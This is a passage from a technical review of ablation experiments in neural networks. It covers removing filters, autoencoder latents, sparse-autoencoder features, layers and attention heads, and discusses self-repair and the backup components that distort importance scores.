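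Abbasi-Asl and Yu also calculated the accuracy drop for each class, and described each filter by the classes that lost the most and the least accuracy. For example, removing one filter in the fifth layer most reduced accuracy on classes such as arch bridges and soup bowls, and the image patches that most strongly activated it contained smooth, elliptical curves. Removing another mainly reduced accuracy on classes that show a single long object, such as an oboe or a banjo. These descriptions are easy to check against the images, but they illustrate them with only three filters, all among the most important in the layer.

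### A classifier and an image generator

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ablated filters in both a classifier and an image generator, but chose the filters differently for each network.

Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 scene classifier trained on Places. For each kind of scene, they removed the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy fell on a two-way test. In this test, the network distinguishes that kind of scene from all others, and guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the four most important filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on the test from 81.4% to 64.0%.

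The generator was a Progressive GAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images, trained on photographs of churches. It has no correct answer to get wrong, so Bau and colleagues ranked its filters by how well their activity matched the trees in the finished images. They marked the area where a filter was most active, used a separate network to mark the trees, and calculated

overlap = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one)

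They removed the filters with the highest overlap and measured how much of the image trees still covered.

| | Classifier | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| What "important" means | Removing the filter alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts | The filter's activity overlaps with trees in the image |
| Filters removed | Top 20 of 512 | Top 20 of 512 |
| Effect on the target | Two-way accuracy falls from 81.4% to 53.5% | Tree area falls by 53.3% |
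| Effect on everything else | Accuracy over all classes falls from 53.3% to 52.6% | Buildings remain, including parts the trees had hidden |

In the classifier, a filter's importance is measured by the damage that removing it causes. Bau and colleagues ranked the filters on training images and measured the effect of removing the top 20 on new images, so the result isn't just due to a lucky selection. In the generator, they ranked filters only by how well they correlated with trees, and the ablation tests whether those filters help to draw trees. This ranking would miss a filter that helped to draw trees but matched them poorly. The earlier *GAN Dissection* (2018) also selected filters by their measured effect on the trees, which is closer to the definition used for the classifier.

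The classifier lost 27.9 of the 31.4 points it had above guessing, or 89%, while the generator lost about half of its tree area. This doesn't show that the classifier relies more heavily on its top 20 filters, because the two experiments selected filters and measured their effects differently. Both experiments support the conclusion that a small set of filters has a large effect on one kind of content and a small effect on the rest.

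Bau and colleagues also ran the reverse test on the classifier. When they kept only the 20 most important filters for ski resorts and removed the other 492, two-way accuracy was still 77.7%, although accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. On average across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 filters lowered two-way accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

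### Evidence from 2026

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found similar class-specific damage in a deeper network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They estimated how much each channel (a filter's feature map) contributed to the network's top prediction, then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely linked to black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Eliminating a class took fewer removals when they chose channels by contribution rather than by activity.

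Melander and colleagues tried the same approach on a vision transformer, treating tokens as positions and hidden dimensions as channels, and the ablations worked less well. They suggest that transformers may need a different way of combining values across tokens. Some of a transformer's hidden dimensions also have no privileged basis, so removing them one by one may not be comparable to removing filters. The weaker effect therefore doesn't show that transformers are less specialised.

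In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) revisited why removing some filters does so little damage. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time from ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 networks trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. They counted a channel as relevant to the task if its average activity correlated with the correct-class margin, and as replaceable if other channels in the same layer could predict its activity.

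When removing a channel did more than negligible damage, they filled it in with a prediction from its eight best substitutes. This helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage. Among channels of similar relevance, better predictions tended to undo more damage (correlation 0.218), while relevance was not correlated with the amount undone (−0.004). This is partly expected, since a better copy should repair more. The evidence about the damage itself is weaker. A score based on how little of the layer's input variation a channel captures had a correlation of 0.125 with low damage, and including the channel's substitutes in the score raised this only to 0.171.

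Safaai and colleagues found a clearer difference when they pruned many channels at once. In all three networks, the best measure based on input variation and substitutes preserved more accuracy than the best measure based on relevance. In VGG-16, though, removing the channels with the smallest weights worked better than either.

Most of these networks are old designs, but Safaai and colleagues also ran a small test on ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture from 2022, using a hundred ImageNet classes. They again found that replaceability was a better guide to pruning than relevance. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) reconstructed the input image from single late channels in four convolutional networks, one of them a ConvNeXt. Each reconstruction kept the overall scene but differed from the others in texture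 and colour. This overlap may help explain why removing one channel often does little damage, though the reconstructions alone don't establish this.

Selectivity can be a poor guide to a neuron's importance in transformers too. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a transformer that reconstructs radar images. Restoring the clean values of the 36 neurons most selective for speckle noise didn't improve the reconstruction, but restoring those of 64 other neurons recovered 44.1% of the lost correlation with the true scene.

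## Removing autoencoder latent dimensions, and how this compares with filters

To ablate a latent dimension, an experimenter encodes an input x into its code z, replaces one coordinate zᵢ with a value r, decodes the altered code and measures how much worse the reconstruction has become. If e is the encoder, g the decoder and D a distance between two images, then

damageᵢ = E[D(g(z with zᵢ = r), x)] − E[D(g(z), x)], with z = e(x)

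where E is the average over the test inputs. The second term accounts for the errors that the autoencoder makes even when it is intact. The procedure needs no labels, because the input itself is the correct output.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, compare the altered output with the intact reconstruction instead of the input:

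CESᵢ = E[‖g(z) − g(z with zᵢ = v)‖²]

This score, which they call causal effect strength, can never be negative, so a change that improves the image also counts as an effect. They applied it to six kinds of variational autoencoder (VAE) on five image datasets, training 90 networks in all.

They set v to values between −3 and 3. That range suits a VAE's latents, which have means near 0 and variances near 1, but not those of a plain autoencoder, which can have any scale. Suppose a latent has mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the decoder multiplies it by 1/s, so the size of its contribution to the image doesn't depend on s. Zeroing the latent changes the image by an average squared distance of 1. Setting it to 3 changes the image by an average squared distance of 1 + 9/s², which is 1.0009 if s is 100 and 90,001 if s is 0.01.

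The protocol also failed on one of the six VAE designs, the VQ-VAE, whose scores were close to zero. A VQ-VAE replaces each vector the encoder outputs with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. Roy and colleagues treat the low scores as a limitation of their method, and they are surely right, since the decoder generates the whole image from these codes. One possible reason for the scores is that an altered vector often still has the same nearest entry, which leaves the output unchanged.

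### A latent's share of the reconstruction

Chen and Fuge (2024), in *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume*, express the damage as a share of the total. They prune a latent by fixing it at its mean, and define the explained reconstruction of a set of latents P as

R(P) = damage from pruning P / damage from pruning every latent

In a linear autoencoder that performs principal component analysis, with squared error as the distance, each latent's share of the total damage equals the share of variance that its component explains. The two-latent autoencoder from the rotation example has damages of 4 and 1, so its latents explain 80% and 20% of the variance.

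In a nonlinear autoencoder, the shares of the reconstruction explained by each latent need not add up to 100%. Suppose the decoder outputs z₁z₂, where the two latents are independent and have mean zero. Pruning either one makes the output zero on every input, so each latent explains 100% of the reconstruction.

The opposite test keeps one latent and sets all the others to zero. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025) describes a ranking of this kind by Eivazi and colleagues, who decoded each latent alone and ranked first the one whose output had the most energy. They then added the other latents one at a time, choosing the best addition at each step. In the example above, keeping either latent alone gives an output of zero, so each latent explains nothing by this test, even though it explains everything when it is the only one removed.

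Chen and Fuge also show when an experimenter can rank latents without ablating them. Their method, Least Volume, adds a penalty on the product of the latents' standard deviations, which pushes the autoencoder to use as few latents as possible. It also limits the decoder, so that moving the code by a distance d moves the output by at most Kd. Under this limit, pruning the latents in P raises the average reconstruction error by at most

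K √(Σ σᵢ²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of latent i and the sum runs over P. The proof takes two steps. Pruning moves the code by the distance between the latents and their means, and the average square of that distance is Σσᵢ². The output then moves by at most K times as far, and the error can't grow by more than the output moves. If K is 1, pruning two latents with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04 adds at most 0.05 to the error.

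Without a limit on K, a small standard deviation doesn't show that a latent is unimportant, because the encoder can shrink the latent and the decoder can magnify it again. When Chen and Fuge removed the limit, the standard deviations fell by orders of magnitude, but the autoencoder did not need fewer latents. With the limit in place, the correlation between a latent's standard deviation and its explained reconstruction was close to 1 for nearly all the penalties they tested. This is good evidence that standard deviation can replace ablation as a way to rank latents in autoencoders of this type. The bound works in only one direction, though, so a latent can have a large standard deviation and still contribute little to the reconstruction.

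Plain autoencoders don't order their latents by importance. *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) describes a convolutional autoencoder with seven latents, trained ten times. When the researchers reconstructed images from the first k latents and zeroed the rest, quality didn't improve steadily as k grew, and the latents that mattered most differed from run to run. They conclude that all the latents contribute roughly equally. But they also found that leaving out some latents hurt reconstruction more than leaving out others, which suggests that the contributions are unequal and in an arbitrary order. Either way, latent 3 in one run has no particular relation to latent 3 in another.

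### Ranking latents by their activity

Fan (2017), in *Autoencoder Node Saliency*, scores latents from their values alone, without removing anything. The first score sorts a latent's values into the bins of a histogram and computes

NED = 1 − H / log₂ k

where H is the entropy of the histogram and k is the number of bins that contain any values. NED stands for normalised entropy difference. It is 0 if the values are spread evenly over the occupied bins and 1 if they all fall into one. If four bins hold 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the values, NED is 0.88.

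Fan treats latents with a score near 1 as redundant, because a nearly constant value carries almost no information about the input. That is reasonable if the experimenter replaces the latent with its mean, but zeroing a latent that always equals 0.98 removes a constant from the decoder's calculations, which could do a lot of damage. Even mean replacement could do harm, since a latent that varies only between 0.50 and 0.51 may fall into a single bin while the decoder multiplies it by a large weight.

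Fan's other score measures how well a latent separates two classes, although the autoencoder never saw their labels. Ideally, one class would fill the lower half of the histogram and the other class the upper half. The score is

SNS = −Σ Pᵣ log₂ qᵣ

where Pᵣ is the share of the data in bin r and qᵣ is the share of that bin that belongs to the expected class. Fan computes this for both ways of assigning the classes to the halves and keeps the lower result. A perfect latent scores 0. In an autoencoder with 256 latents trained on handwritten digits, the best latent for telling 0 from 1 scored 0.04, and the best for telling 4 from 9 scored 0.44. If every bin were equally pure, these scores would correspond to 97% and 74% of each bin belonging to the expected class.

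Neither score measures how much damage removing a latent does. A latent that separates 4 from 9 might affect only the few pixels that close the top of the 9, while a latent for the slant of the handwriting could affect most of the stroke without helping to identify the digit. Fan didn't test the rankings by ablation. Meyes and colleagues ran an ablation test on their digit classifier and found that a unit was more important the further the distribution of its incoming weights had moved from its random starting point.

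### Effects on the other latents

Reconstruction error shows how much the image changed but not what changed in it. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, get more detail by encoding the altered image again. They replace latent j with a value drawn at random from its usual distribution, decode, re-encode and record how far each latent k has moved:

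Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(hₖ(z with zⱼ resampled) − hₖ(z))²]

Here h is the result of decoding and then re-encoding a code. The diagonal entry Mⱼⱼ is close to 0 if the encoder cannot detect the change to latent j in the image, and close to 1 if it recovers the new value almost exactly. The factor of ½ is there because two independent draws from a distribution with variance 1 have an average squared difference of 2.

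The other entries show which latents belong together. Suppose a network stores an angle θ in two latents, as cos θ and sin θ, so that the code for every real input lies on a circle. At 45 degrees the code is (0.71, 0.71). Zeroing the first latent gives (0, 0.71), a point inside the circle that no input produces. If the decoder draws the image for the nearest point on the circle, re-encoding gives (0, 1), so the second latent changes even though only the first was zeroed. Leeb and colleagues suggest treating such a pair as one latent. In a VAE with 24 latents trained on drawings of coloured 3D scenes, they found that two latents similarly encoded the floor's colour together.

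In the same network, a standard correlation-based measure linked both latent 4 and latent 20 to object size. Resampling latent 20 changed latent 4, but not vice versa. Leeb and colleagues conclude that latent 20 controls size and that latent 4 was only correlated with it. The intervention therefore corrected the correlation-based result, but the method is limited to structure that lines up with the latents' axes, and they tested it mainly on synthetic images.

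### Latents that the decoder ignores

When the information in a latent would improve a VAE's reconstruction by less than it would add to the training penalty, the latent ends up as noise that the decoder ignores. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

*ARD-VAE* (2025) reports that collapsed latents have low but nonzero estimated variances, which differ from one latent to another, so no simple threshold can count them in every setting. A more direct test is to change a latent and check whether the decoder's output varies. The paper reports that it hardly does for collapsed latents.

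A recent case from robotics shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. Action Chunking Transformers (ACT) are a popular method for teaching robots from human demonstrations. The decoder receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and a code of 32 latents, and predicts the next 100 actions. In training, an encoder computes the code from the actions the human took. When the robot acts on its own, there are no human actions to encode, so ACT sets every latent to zero.

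The original ACT paper reported that training without the encoder cut the average success rate on two simulated tasks from 35.3% to 2%. *The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, September 2026) repeated the experiment and didn't find this drop. With the original images and ten pairs of training runs, the success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder (95% confidence interval −7.0 to +13.6). This rules out a 33-point loss from removing the encoder in the tested setting, but not a smaller loss or a small gain. The cause of the drop in the original paper remains unknown.

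Kang also tested the latents in trained networks, without retraining. A latent counts as active if the mean that the encoder assigns to it has a variance above 0.01 across inputs. To measure whether the decoder benefits from the code, Kang compared the reconstruction error with sampled latents to the error with all latents at zero:

z-advantage = (E_zero − E_sample) / E_zero

The z-advantage is the increase in error from zeroing the whole code, divided by the error after zeroing. At ACT's default penalty, no latent was active and the z-advantage was close to zero. Both results held when Kang made the penalty 10,000 times weaker. The test can detect useful latents when they exist. On a different task, pushing an object across a table, two of the 32 latents were active and the z-advantage was 14.4%. With no penalty, the z-advantage reached 84% on one of ACT's own tasks, meaning that zeroing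 the code made the error about six times larger.

An active latent can still be useless to the decoder. When Kang let each latent carry a certain amount of information without penalty, up to all 32 counted as active by the variance threshold, but the z-advantage, which is measured by ablation, stayed near zero.

One way this can happen is that the decoder already has the information from another source. Suppose a decoder has to predict a number t, which has mean 0 and variance 1. It receives a latent z, which equals t plus noise of variance 1, and an observation o, which equals t plus noise of variance 0.01. The best prediction weights each source by its precision, the inverse of its noise variance, and the prior for t counts as a further source with precision 1:

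prediction = (100·o + 1·z) / (100 + 1 + 1)

When the decoder has the observation, the weight on z in its best prediction is 1/102. The errors of that prediction are uncorrelated with z, so zeroing z raises the squared error by the weight squared times the variance of z, which is (1/102)² × 2, or about 0.0002. Without the observation, the best prediction would be z/2, and zeroing z would raise the error by (1/2)² × 2 = 0.5. The latent carries the same information in both cases, but zeroing it does 2,601 times as much damage when the decoder lacks the observation.

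Kang's experiments don't establish that this is the reason in ACT. In one test, a coin flip set the height at which the robot passed a cube. The encoder received this information in the recorded actions, but at the start of the movement the decoder could get it only from the latents. At penalty weights of 0.001 and above, a separate classifier correctly predicted the height from the encoder's means 57–73% of the time, yet the latents hardly helped the decoder. The noise added to each latent is a more likely explanation, since it could hide such a weak signal.

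An ordinary autoencoder's decoder receives only the code, so a latent's information can be redundant only if other latents also carry it. In a network like ACT, the decoder also receives the observation, which may hold the same information, so removing a latent can do little damage even if no other latent carries its information.

### Sparse autoencoders as tools

Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder to study another network, whose activations it reconstructs. Removing one of the autoencoder's latents removes a direction from that network's activations, so they measure the damage as a change in the network's output, such as a class score or the probability of a word, rather than as reconstruction error.

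In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) attached sparse autoencoders to a VAE with ten latents. One sparse autoencoder split the VAE's convolutional features into 8,192 latents, and another split the ten-number code into 20. They count a sparse latent as dead if it is active less than 0.1% of the time. With at most 50 active at once, 34.4% were dead on a dataset of simple shapes and 62.7% on coloured 3D scenes. Zeroing a dead sparse latent or a collapsed VAE latent has little or no effect, but for different reasons: the dead latent is almost always zero already, while the collapsed one still varies but the decoder doesn't use it.

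A sparse autoencoder never reproduces its host's activations exactly. If h is the host's activation, then

h = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ + error

where b is a constant, zⱼ is the activity of latent j and dⱼ is its direction. The cleanest ablation subtracts zⱼdⱼ from h and leaves the error in place, so the host loses only the contribution of one latent.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen ablated single latents in this way in four language models. Researchers often choose latents whose activity correlates with a behaviour, and Guo, Li and Chen tested whether such evidence predicts the effect of ablation. They made one prediction from a linear probe, which fits the model's log-probability for the right answer to the latent's activity across prompts, and another from the gradient, the slope of that log-probability along the latent's direction.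 The table gives the share of non-zero effects whose sign each method predicted correctly.

| Model | Gradient | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe appears to do worse than chance, partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe reads only the last token of the prompt, where many of the latents are never active, so it predicts zero effect for them. Averaging over positions removed most of these zero predictions, but the probe still overstated the effects of changing a latent.

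In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a standard discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is. The sign comparison is better evidence because they planned it in advance.

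### Suppressing a latent or blurring the image

In a convolutional classifier, an experimenter can compare removing a latent with removing the part of the image that activates it. Sharma (2026) did both in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, using a ConvNeXt-Tiny trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft, which it did with 92.2% accuracy. The sparse autoencoder had 8,192 latents and took the network's last feature maps, a 7 by 7 grid, as input. Sharma chose eight latents that responded to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

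| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's logit | Drop in the random control | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the latent at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Suppress the latent at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 patches around it | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |

Blurring the larger area lowered the logit 46 times as much as suppressing the latent everywhere. The gap was even wider for a latent that responded mainly to the fairings under the wings. Blurring changed 54% of the predictions on that latent's images, while suppressing the latent everywhere lowered the logit by only 0.012.

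Blurring part of the aircraft removes all the information the network could use from it and changes every latent that responds to it, whereas suppression removes only one of 8,192 latents. Suppressing a latent at a single position has an especially small effect because the network averages over all 49 positions before it classifies the image. These results fit Sharma's conclusion that the latents point to relevant regions but aren't decisive on their own.

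The control for suppression is weak, however. It removed a randomly chosen latent, and in a sparse code most latents are inactive on any given image, so the control probably changed nothing in many cases. The comparison shows that the chosen latents do something, but not that they do more than other active latents. (Sharma's ablation also discards the autoencoder's error, so the drops for suppression are relative to an unablated reconstruction and not to the original network.)

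Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, reports much larger effects. Flovik trained sparse autoencoders on the final representations of a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, then used a latent to edit the weights of the last layer:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ connects coordinate j of the representation to class i, cⱼ is the latent's decoder weight on that coordinate, and α sets the strength. Suppressing the main latent for churches cut the ResNet's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes. The method was similarly selective in the ViT.

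This doesn't contradict the aircraft study. Once α|cⱼ| reaches 1, the edit deletes all of coordinate j, including what other latents contribute to it. Flovik also chose the dominant latent for each class, while Sharma chose latents for their visual variety. Churches and golf balls are also easier to tell apart than two families of airliner. The edit worked in both a convolutional network and a transformer, which is useful evidence that both have class-specific directions near their output. But Flovik adjusts the edit's strength, so equal success doesn't mean that the two networks depend on these directions equally.

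### Latents and filters side by side

No published study appears to have run the same ablation protocol on both the latents of a standalone autoencoder and the filters of a classifier. Roy and colleagues' 90 networks were all VAEs, and the sparse autoencoders in the other studies were tools for analyzing other networks. Any comparison therefore has to combine separate experiments, and the units differ in almost every respect that affects how much damage removing them does.

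| | Latent of a standalone autoencoder | Filter of a classifier | Latent of a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 to 2,048 per network in the studies above | 22,720 in a ResNet-50 | 8,192 for one layer of ConvNeXt-Tiny |
| Spatial sharing | Usually none, with one number for the whole image | Same weights at every position, one number for each | Same direction at every position or token, one number for each |
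| Neutral value | The mean, which is about 0 in a VAE | Often 0 after a ReLU, meaning "pattern absent" | 0, its value on most inputs |
| Output measure | Reconstruction error | Accuracy, class margin or loss | Output of the host network |
| Redundancy | Other latents, or another input to the decoder | Similar filters in the same layer | Other latents and the error term |
| Class labels | Not used in training or in measuring damage | Used in both | Depends on the host network |

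Effect sizes are not comparable, because reconstruction error and accuracy are measured on different scales. Counts of unimportant units aren't comparable either, unless the studies define "unimportant" the same way. Kang's threshold is a variance of 0.01, and Roy, Misra and Singh's is an activation rate of 0.1%. Chen and Fuge discard latents until the joint loss exceeds 1% of the total. Each rule would classify some units differently from the others.

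Correlations have no units, so they can be used to compare how well an easily computed score predicts damage in different networks, but the score has to be the same in each. The correlation of nearly 1 for standard deviation in Least Volume autoencoders can't be compared with the weak or negative correlations for class selectivity in classifiers. Someone would first have to measure how well the standard deviation of a filter's activity predicts the damage from removing that filter.

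Comparing which inputs each ablation affects most is also valid. An experimenter could measure how much removing a latent dimension raises an autoencoder's reconstruction error on each class of test images, then compare the results with the per-class accuracy losses that Zhou and colleagues measured for filters.

Two experiments would allow a closer comparison. A convolutional autoencoder has its own filters, so researchers could ablate its filters and its latents on the same images and measure reconstruction error for both. Any difference would then come from the type of unit and its place in the network, not from the task. Researchers could also pass an autoencoder's reconstructions to a fixed classifier and measure how much accuracy drops when a latent is removed, since accuracy is the usual measure for filters. However, a classifier trained on sharp photographs may fail on reconstructions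 because they are slightly blurred, regardless of which latent is missing.

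## Removing whole layers and blocks

Removing a whole layer is a larger intervention than removing a filter or a latent dimension, which leaves the rest of the layer working. The harm from removing a layer depends heavily on whether the signal has another path through the network.

### Layers with and without a bypass

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 by deleting one layer or block at a time, without retraining. One was a 15-layer VGG, which has no residual connections. They gave all its layers 128 channels so that the neighbours of a deleted layer would still fit together. The other was a 110-layer ResNet, arranged in 54 blocks with a residual connection around each.

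Deleting any single layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the size of the feature maps had a modest effect. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

Because the two networks share a dataset and an output measure, we can conclude that deleting a layer harms the VGG far more than deleting a block harms the ResNet. This doesn't show that a VGG layer contributes more to the output, because deletion gives the next VGG layer a kind of input it never received in training, while the next ResNet block receives its usual input minus one term. We also can't use the VGG results to rank its layers, because every deletion reduces accuracy to the same floor.

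### Many paths or gradual refinement

Veit and colleagues explain the ResNet's resilience by writing out its formula. If the input is y₀ and two blocks compute f₁ and f₂, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a ResNet, the signal can pass through each block or skip it, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes the half that pass through it, whereas deleting a layer from a VGG breaks its only path. On this account, a ResNet resembles an ensemble, a group of networks whose combined answer changes little when a few are removed.

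Two further experiments fit this account. When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, it was still around 20%, although only about a thousandth of the paths remained. Veit and colleagues give this fraction as roughly a millionth, but 2⁴⁴/2⁵⁴ is about 0.001. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of blocks, which put the blocks in an order not used in training.

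Counting paths exaggerates how much a deletion removes, though. If each of the 54 blocks is linear and adds 5% of its input, together they multiply the input by 1.05⁵⁴, or about 13.9. Deleting one block removes half the paths but lowers the output by only 4.8%, because a path through k blocks carries just 0.05ᵏ of the input and the long paths contribute almost nothing. Veit and colleagues similarly found that, although more than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, most of the gradient during training came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep, or about 5 to 17 blocks.

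The path account also does not explain how a block can still work when its input has changed. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) suggests that the blocks in one stage of a ResNet (a run of blocks with feature maps of the same size) all refine the same set of features. If so, deleting a block makes the features somewhat less precise, but the next block still receives the kind of features it was trained on. This would explain why the blocks that change the size of the feature maps matter more, since a new set of features begins there. It would also explain why reordering does so little harm, since Veit and colleagues swapped only blocks with matching dimensions.

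Greff and colleagues turn this idea into a testable condition. Let aₖ be a feature's value after block k, and A the value it is converging to. If the blocks refine the feature without shifting it systematically, then

E[aₖ − A] = 0 for every k

Subtracting the condition for block k − 1 from the condition for block k gives E[fₖ] = 0, so each block's output must average zero. On 5,000 images, the average error in a 50-layer ResNet was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The fourth stage seemed to underestimate its features.

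The near-zero averages are good evidence for refinement. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence, because a running sum usually gets closer to its final value as terms are added, whatever the terms are. Where a block's mean output is zero, deleting the block is the same ablation as replacing its output with the mean.

Both accounts predict that deleting one block does little harm, so the deletions alone can't decide between them.

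### Self-repair in language models

In a language model, later layers can also compensate for part of the loss from an ablation by changing their output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured two effects of each layer on the logit of the predicted token. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit. The *total effect* is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

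For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because an ablation may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower the predicted token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

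An earlier study had suggested that dropout causes self-repair. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount ranged from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's original effect on others, where the model did better without the head.

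Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation, which scales up the other contributions on the residual path when an ablation shortens the total. If the final normalisation divides by S before the ablation and by S′ after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in the scaling factor offsets 38% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

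The amount of repair also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore disturb the residual path more than the other methods and still lower the correct token's logit less.

Rushing and Nanda's tentative explanation for the rest of the repair resembles Greff and colleagues' account of ResNets. Each layer may treat the current state as a guess at the answer and correct its remaining errors, so that a later head does a job if an earlier one hasn't. As evidence against this, Rushing and Nanda also report that some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to be repaired at all.

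### Counterweights that exist before the ablation

Measurements can show self-repair even when no spare part switches on after a loss, despite what the word "repair" suggests. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later component that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair.

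Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then changed these neurons' values by degrees, on a scale λ, instead of just removing the neurons. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at 0 it is halfway between its values on a true statement and the matching false one, and at −1 the two values are swapped.

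A spare part would stay idle until the signal became weak enough and then start to contribute. What Ahmad and colleagues found was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is another unit's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the slope. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core neurons even in the intact model. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

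This is good evidence against spare parts in the true-or-false task. It is weaker evidence about how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

Their scale also shows why one ablation method can amount to different interventions in two networks. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 3, so setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement corresponds to λ = −3, far beyond a swap. If the values had been 1 and −1, zero ablation would correspond to λ = 0.

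Whole layers can also counteract each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual path. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern appears during pretraining, and the later layer cancels more when the earlier one writes more. Removing a layer from these models therefore also removes the next layer's correction to it.

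Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. So even among transformers, a neighbouring layer's correction may reduce the damage from removing one layer in some model families but not in others. The pattern also complicates the idea of steady refinement, since part of what a layer writes is gone one layer later.

### How backups distort importance scores

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, where they were found on a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three attention heads, called the primary heads, help write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three lowers the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

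As in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, removing one head at a time makes both groups look less important than they are. A better score can't always fix this, because the paper proves that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation damage. In that case, no score calculated from these quantities can distinguish them.

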